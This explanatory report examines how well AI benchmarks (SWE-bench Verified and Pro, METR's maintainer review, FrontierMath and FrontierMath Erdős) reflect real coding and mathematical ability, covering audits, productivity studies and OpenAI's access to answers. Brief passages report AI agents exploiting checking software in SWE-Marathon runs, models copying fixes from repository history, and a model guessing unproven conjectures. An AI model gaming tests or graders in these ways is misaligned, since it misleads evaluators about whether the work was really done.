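OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks: 731 are public, Scale AI keeps 858 private, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. The benchmark excludes trivial fixes, and the average solution changes 107 lines in about four files.

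To limit contamination, SWE-bench Pro takes its public tasks from repositories under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Its developers expected companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. Raykar doubts this, because AI laboratories have trained on pirated material. But OpenAI's February audit found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

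To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expect. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. The additions solve the problem of narrow tests, but they make the benchmark less realistic because they give the model more information than a working engineer would usually have.

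GPT-5 led the first published results with 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI. Leodex, a small news site, attributes this score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The early scores were artificially low because runs stopped at 50 turns or a cost of $2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits, but 42.7% in the main results of the revised paper. A large part of the apparent progress may therefore come from more generous limits.

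OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, counted 249. Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as tests that require one particular solution and prompts that leave out necessary details. Some prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

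| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865, of which 731 public |
| Repositories | 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Average length of a fix | 11 lines | 107 lines |
| Tasks OpenAI examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks it judged faulty | 82 (16.4% of the set) | 200 to 249 (27.4% to 34.1% of the public set) |

The audit makes the 80.3% score hard to explain. That score corresponds to about 587 solved tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones. Even a model that solved every sound task must have passed 56 broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for about 30 of these. For the other 26, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required, unless OpenAI was too strict in calling some of those tasks broken. With the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, the number is 36 instead of 26.

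*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set posted on the forum LessWrong, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Models can also pass a broken task by copying the solution from the project's stored history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way. Epoch prevents this on Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue.

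### What developers report instead

No single test has replaced Verified, which Epoch now labels "Flawed". Anthropic kept reporting both benchmarks for a time, but *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe leaving out problems that showed signs of memorisation. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cited Cognition's FrontierCode, a test that also requires code to meet the standards of high-quality production software. According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 tied for first place with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index and led its rivals with 43.5% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of business workflows.

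Other new benchmarks use longer tasks or private code, and scores on them are much lower. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, and leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of runs, the agent tried to exploit the checking software or its surroundings instead of doing the work as intended. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, none of it on the public internet. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, less than half of what its predecessor reportedly scored on Pro. Real-SWE's tasks may simply be harder. There are also only ten of them, and running each one many times does not make the sample more varied. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a score of 80% on public repositories predicts similar success on a company's own code.

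## Whether code that passes the tests is acceptable work

SWE-bench counts a task as solved when the tests pass. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the proposed change, or patch, and can reject it for problems the tests don't cover, such as untidy code or damage to another part of the program. If SWE-bench scores show how often a model produces acceptable work, maintainers should accept most of the patches that pass.

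### How maintainers judged passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a study that directly checked whether code that passes the tests is acceptable work. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three repositories supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and the 31 that failed were included as a side check.

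METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the repositories on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would, without telling them which patches came from models. The projects' automatic checks no longer ran on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook any missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

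Reviewers often disagree about code, so METR also submitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Before adjustment, maintainers accepted about four in ten of the passing patches. METR says they would reject roughly half, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

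The human baseline of 68% is imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A true rate of 55% would reduce the gap to about 16 points, and a rate of 81% would increase it to about 30. The comparison also favours people. Developers usually revise a patch after feedback before a project merges it, while each model had one attempt. Some maintainers may also have recognised code that is now part of their own project. For these reasons, METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

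### Reasons for refusal, and changes between models

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke unrelated code, and others did not properly fix the reported problem. The last reason is the most damaging for SWE-bench, because its tests are supposed to detect patches that don't fix the problem.

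Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the problem. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4, although many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

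METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
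| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second when models are scored by the tests, but ties with the oldest model when they are scored by the maintainers' decisions. The exact order is unreliable because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to give stable estimates. The sevenfold to twentyfold drop in the newer models' estimates is harder to attribute to this instability.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

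### The patches that failed the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would also refuse every patch that failed the tests. It gives two reasons for this assumption. Reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and in METR's side check the tests rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. However, METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of Verified suggests that the tests reject valid patches more often than that.

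A rough upper limit assumes that OpenAI's figure of 16.4% faulty tasks also applies to METR's sample, that the models failed all of the faulty tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted those patches as often as passing ones. Adjusted acceptance would then rise by about 9 points, leaving a gap of about 15. The assumption that maintainers would reject every failing patch could therefore account for a good part of the headline gap, but probably not all of it. It does not affect the finding that maintainers accepted about 40% of passing AI patches and 68% of human ones.

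### METR's trials with experienced developers

These results help explain why AI slowed developers down in an earlier trial, a finding that surprised many people. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to speed them up. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. METR now considers the slowdown slightly less surprising, given how many passing patches maintainers reject. The slowdown may be partly due to the time it takes to check and repair patches that are nearly right.

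The slowdown was measured with tools that are now out of date. In a February 2026 update on a later trial, METR estimated that ten developers from the original group finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero effect, but METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025.

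METR also thinks these figures may be far too low, because developers withheld from the trial some work they expected AI to speed up. METR (2026) adds in a progress report that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes time spent on each task a poor measure. METR has since surveyed developers as well, though METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

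### A company that doubled its output

Company records cover much more work than a trial can, but companies don't assign AI tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

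Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

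The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so the increase did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

The company merged most of its AI-written code, but this does not necessarily conflict with METR's result, because its developers could correct a patch before submitting it or after a review. The models in METR's study could not. The standard of review also changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%.

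A merge at this company in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of good code than approval from one of METR's maintainers. Merges in open-source projects call for the same caution. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones, possibly because they were smaller in scope. However, pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones.

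The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it cannot rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The company's records also can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores produce more useful work. The researchers tried to estimate how much output jumped with each of three Claude models released between September 2025 and February 2026. They could not separate these jumps from the effect of AI use across the company, which was rising steeply at every release. As a check, they added a fake release date in August 2025, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. August was an imperfect comparison, though, because Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out that month.

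Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. SWE-bench Verified consists largely of old code, and Brand and Denain found that half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models do well on that code, but it is public and probably in their training data, so their scores may be a poor guide to how much they help with a company's own old code. Age may not explain the difference in output, though, because the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

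### From written code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effect of AI past the point where code is merged. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date a year earlier. The comparison group comes from the previous year because those developers were less likely to be using AI privately. The study compares each pair's public activity for about 30 weeks after adoption.

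The researchers studied three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a task alone. Together, these tools raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 180%, but releases (the finished versions developers publish) rose by only 30%. The 180% is the sum of three effects that the researchers estimated partly on different groups of developers, so it does not describe a typical developer who adopted one new tool.

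To explain the decline, they treat software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human work:

Gain at a stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is the factor by which output at the previous stage grew. θ is how strongly a stage depends on that output, and σ is how easily more of it can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives 1.54, or 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. The other predictions below come from the same calculation.

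| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | All three generations, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting value | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if human work at the later stages stayed the same. This illustrates how a large gain in the kind of work SWE-bench measures could have a small effect on finished software. It is not a forecast, because Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and newer agents also help with later stages.

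Periods of unusual activity could have produced some of the measured gains, because people often try a new tool when they are starting a busy project. The researchers checked this with two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting effect of about 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. The result for releases is less solid. Of the three agents in that group, only Claude Code had a clear effect, at 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

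App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which.

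None of this shows that AI-written code is unacceptable. A developer can write excellent code for an app that nobody wants, and SWE-bench was not meant to measure demand. Human review and planning may also be slow for reasons unrelated to the models. But Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports Demirer's view that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI still does badly. To that extent, the small rise in releases reflects missing abilities that a SWE-bench score does not show.

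### How well SWE-bench scores predict software work

To show that a benchmark predicts results outside it, researchers need both kinds of results for the same models. Of these studies, only METR's maintainer review has both, and it covers just five models. In that sample, large differences in score seem to have some predictive value, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both measures. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed almost the same number of tasks and differed clearly in code quality, so small differences in score do not seem to be informative.

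The score also overstates how much of the work is ready to use. At METR's average rates, a model that scores 60% would have about 24% of its patches accepted as submitted, or 35% after adjusting for how often maintainers reject human patches. That conversion applies to three Python projects and to models released up to September 2025, and it may be too pessimistic for newer models, particularly when a developer gives them feedback.

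Some evidence suggests that better models increase output. Demirer et al. found that the effect on commits among the earliest adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the half-year to February 2026, so even if the new model caused the jump in commits, the score gave little indication of how large that jump would be. He et al. also had difficulty separating the effects of new models from those of rising AI use, which is another reason for caution about the timing.

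A more direct test would be to give maintainers patches from the leading models of 2026, let the models respond to comments, and record how much human time each finished patch takes. METR has proposed a similar study comparing how long AI agents and people need to complete a patch.

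## FrontierMath, research-level problems with checkable answers

FrontierMath can test advanced mathematics without human judges because the answer to a well-posed problem is either right or wrong, whereas a software patch can pass its tests and still be work that a maintainer would refuse. The benchmark consists of several hundred original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them unpublished. When it came out in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, thought AI might need several years to solve the hardest ones, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

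### The tiers and the form of an answer

The original 300 problems fall into three tiers. Tier 1 is at about hard undergraduate level, Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems a doctoral student meets early on. According to Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, each problem has separate ratings for the background knowledge and the creativity it needs, with creativity estimated in hours of an expert's time.

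Scientific American reports that by April 2025, the mathematician Elliot Glazer of Epoch had found that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems, and he moved on to a harder tier, Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each author typically spent weeks on a short research project, then condensed the result into one question whose answer a program could check.

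Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may run Python code while it works, and it submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an exact symbolic expression. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. The model is asked in the prompt to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect the score.

An invented problem, much easier than FrontierMath's, shows what this format requires. Suppose 100 points lie on a circle, and a straight line joins every pair. No three lines cross at the same point inside the circle. How many regions do the lines create inside the circle? For one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests that each added point doubles the count, but six points give 31, not 32.

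A solver can find the true rule by adding the lines one at a time. Each new line creates one region, plus one more for every line it crosses, so the total is 1 plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points gives a line, and every set of four points gives exactly one crossing. For 100 points, the total is 1 + 4,950 + 3,921,225 = 3,926,176.

Nobody would guess that number, and the obvious pattern gives a wildly wrong answer. But a solver could also have a program count the regions for up to ten points, notice that a degree-four polynomial fits all the counts, and evaluate it at 100. The solver would earn the full point without understanding why the polynomial is right.

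### Why it might measure more than mathematics

FrontierMath tests much of what Chollet deliberately left out of ARC-AGI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a solver needs a long chain of correct steps and a lot of accumulated knowledge. The problems are also new, so a web search can turn up background material but not the answers, which is why Epoch AI allows search in some runs. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, reports that ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

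*Thinking Machines* (2025) makes the strong claim that neither brute force nor heuristic shortcuts can solve FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* is more careful. It describes the record that Google's model set in October 2025 as an improvement on short-answer problems that need deep background knowledge and precise calculation. This skill is broad within mathematics but well short of a general ability to reason.

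### What mathematicians found in a model's reasoning

In 2025 OpenAI gave Epoch the full reasoning of its model o3-mini-high on 29 FrontierMath problems, 13 of which it had answered correctly. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) had 14 mathematicians analyse this reasoning for *Beyond benchmark scores*. They all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. On about two-thirds of the problems they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results, and it could often do this even when the problem's author had disguised the technique needed.

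The reviewers were less impressed by the model's rigour. In one case it formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", which resembles fitting a polynomial in the circle problem. It happened in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, though in more than half the model solved the problem as its author had intended. About 75% of all reasoning records contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. One reviewer compared the model to a graduate student who has read widely and can name many results but cannot apply them in a new way.

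The sample was small, OpenAI ran the test with its own harness, and the model is long out of date. Still, the study shows that the answer format can reward a guess, even though the problems were designed to resist guessing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have a similar doubt about mathematics benchmarks in general, because models can also reach correct answers through pattern-matching and heuristic shortcuts.

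High FrontierMath scores at that time did not carry over well even to other mathematics. With Python, o3-mini-high scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own testing. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by someone with a background in mathematics competitions, says that as far as its author knew, the model could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That evidence is informal, but it fits the reviewers' complaint about creativity, because Olympiad problems need little background and usually require a new idea.

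Newer models may depend less on shortcuts. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI had not solved. He said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but the solution OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced in September 2026 was quite close to his own. This is one author's view of one problem, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 study with a current model.

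### The competition between people and o4-mini

Epoch AI also held a *FrontierMath competition* in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025 to find out how well people do. Around forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts took part in eight teams. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and that 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22%, or five problems, all of which at least one team also solved.

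Both human figures are flawed baselines. No team had experts in all four of the specialist areas, so 19% is probably too low, while 35% reflects the best of eight attempts. Tier 3 problems also made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch reweighted the results to correct for this and got 30% and 52%. But the same reweighting predicts a score of about 37% for o4-mini-medium on the full benchmark, where it scored 19%, so the adjusted human figures are doubtful too.

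Epoch settled on a rough human baseline of 30% to 50% and expected AI to pass it clearly by the end of 2025. This forecast was slightly early, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, the top of the human range. The human participants might have done better with more time, since those who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini-medium spent only 5 to 20 minutes on each.

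### OpenAI's funding and its access to the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which Epoch AI was using to test OpenAI's models. Epoch explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems, owns them, and has most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed it scored about 25% on FrontierMath.

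The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and been instructed not even to email about the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check that promise. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the answers, by testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping whatever changes raised the score.

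Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch kept a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. But Glazer said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing this set. According to the later clarification, OpenAI would receive the set's 50 questions but not the solutions. Glazer personally believed o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Epoch published that test in April 2025, and o3 scored lower than OpenAI had claimed, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated.

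Held-out problems are a better check, because a model that had learned the answers should do worse on them. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20 entirely. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
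| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the held-out set, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. These figures do not rule out a modest advantage for OpenAI, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is more reassuring, because Epoch cannot share the answers with other companies unless OpenAI agrees in writing. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 in Epoch's tests.

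### The correction of June 2026

QbitAI reports that OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right.

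On 12 June Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of those are public, so scores on the corrected tier are out of 41.

One of the public problems, fixed earlier, had a mistake in its printed statement. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed but differed from the expected answer. Like the faulty tests in SWE-bench, such errors limit the score of even a perfect solver.

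These errors may also explain part of an apparent limit on what models could solve. In October 2025 Epoch reported that AI had solved 57% of the problems at least once over more than a hundred runs, and that more runs added little. In 32 runs, GPT-5 produced only one solution that Epoch had not seen elsewhere. Epoch concluded that models at the time could solve less than 70% of the benchmark. But the 2026 correction affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so only 57% had been sound. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since models may have solved some flawed problems and missed some sound ones. Still, errors in the answer key probably account for part of the apparent limit.

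### Tier 4 scores from 5% to 97.6%

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

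The test conditions changed over time. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says staff entered the problems by hand for GPT-5 Pro, which could also search the web. The 48% score came from an agent system for mathematicians, described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), that solved 23 of the 48 private problems. Epoch ran that test and hid the problems and the system's work from the developers, but it did not limit the number of model calls.

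The correction makes the jump from 48% to 88% look larger than it was. In the most extreme case, if all 19 flawed Tier 4 problems were among the 48 private ones and no system could score on any of them, the highest possible score would have been 29 out of 48, or 60%. The co-mathematician's 48% would then mean that it solved 79% of the sound problems. The true effect was probably smaller, because correct answers to some of the flawed problems would still have counted.

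The overall rise is still real. At launch, all models combined had solved only three Tier 4 problems, and those solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions. Even if all three problems were sound, that is about 10% of 29, compared with 97.6% for Astra fourteen months later.

Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. QbitAI reports that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated when Astra solved Pantone's problem, because each problem had then been solved at least once by some AI model. Tier 4 is also close to saturation in the usual sense. QbitAI reports 83.0% (34 problems) for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.2% (37 problems) for Claude Fable 5. Sol is therefore three problems behind Fable 5, which is three behind Astra, and gaps of this size could be due to chance. Fable 5's two reported scores, 88% and 90.2%, differ by one problem.

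### What a near-perfect score leaves out

Astra's result is good evidence that a model can answer very hard, precisely stated problems from many branches of mathematics, including problems it has not seen before. It is weaker evidence that the model can write a sound proof, and mathematicians need the argument and its sources as well as the answer. First Proof (2026), in which experts grade complete solutions to research problems, tested Astra on ten problems in October 2026. The reviewers accepted seven of its solutions as correct and found adequate citations in only four. This 70% is not directly comparable with the 97.6%, because the problems were different and there were only ten of them.

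FrontierMath also covers only mathematics, which limits what it can show about general capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put Astra first on a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the equivalent index for software engineering, by 164 to 167. The two models rank differently in the two fields, although the software engineering gap is small and both models are strong in both fields.

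FrontierMath problems represent only part of mathematical research, because each problem's author already knows the answer and has chosen a question whose answer can be checked. Astra solved two of 68 open problems in the first benchmark run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

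## Unsolved problems as a test of mathematical ability

FrontierMath works as a test only while its answers stay secret. Open problems, which mathematicians have posed but not solved, have no known answers to leak. A model whose training data end before a solution appears cannot have memorised that solution. It may still solve the problem by combining published techniques, but much good human mathematics is done the same way.

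A test is harder to build from open problems because they have no answer key, some may be unsolvable, and nobody knows in advance how difficult each one is. Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath and Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, include only problems whose answer is a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this excludes most research questions, which call for a general proof. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in its earlier set have no solution of the required kind.

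### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The model receives a conjecture written in Lean and must prove the conjecture or its negation, so the task can be solved even if the conjecture is false. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement, without redefining its terms or adding assumptions.

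The problems come from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing questions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects them, and in August 2026 he chose 68 of the 652 still open. He wanted problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved before were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. Bloom calls his choice subjective. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, so a single new idea might solve several.

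Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models could run code and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch gave Astra a larger budget than intended because it did not yet know Astra's prices and used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by discarding a third solution, which had cost $405.

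This run alone is only weak evidence of a difference between Astra and the other models. A model with a 3% chance on each problem would solve none of the 68 about 13% of the time (0.97^68). Epoch's further attempts with Astra, which used larger budgets and varied set-ups, are more informative on this point.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
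| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and luck does not explain that or most of its failures. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, and none succeeded. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

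Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total. Two examples are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7, the second of which has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable large n, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

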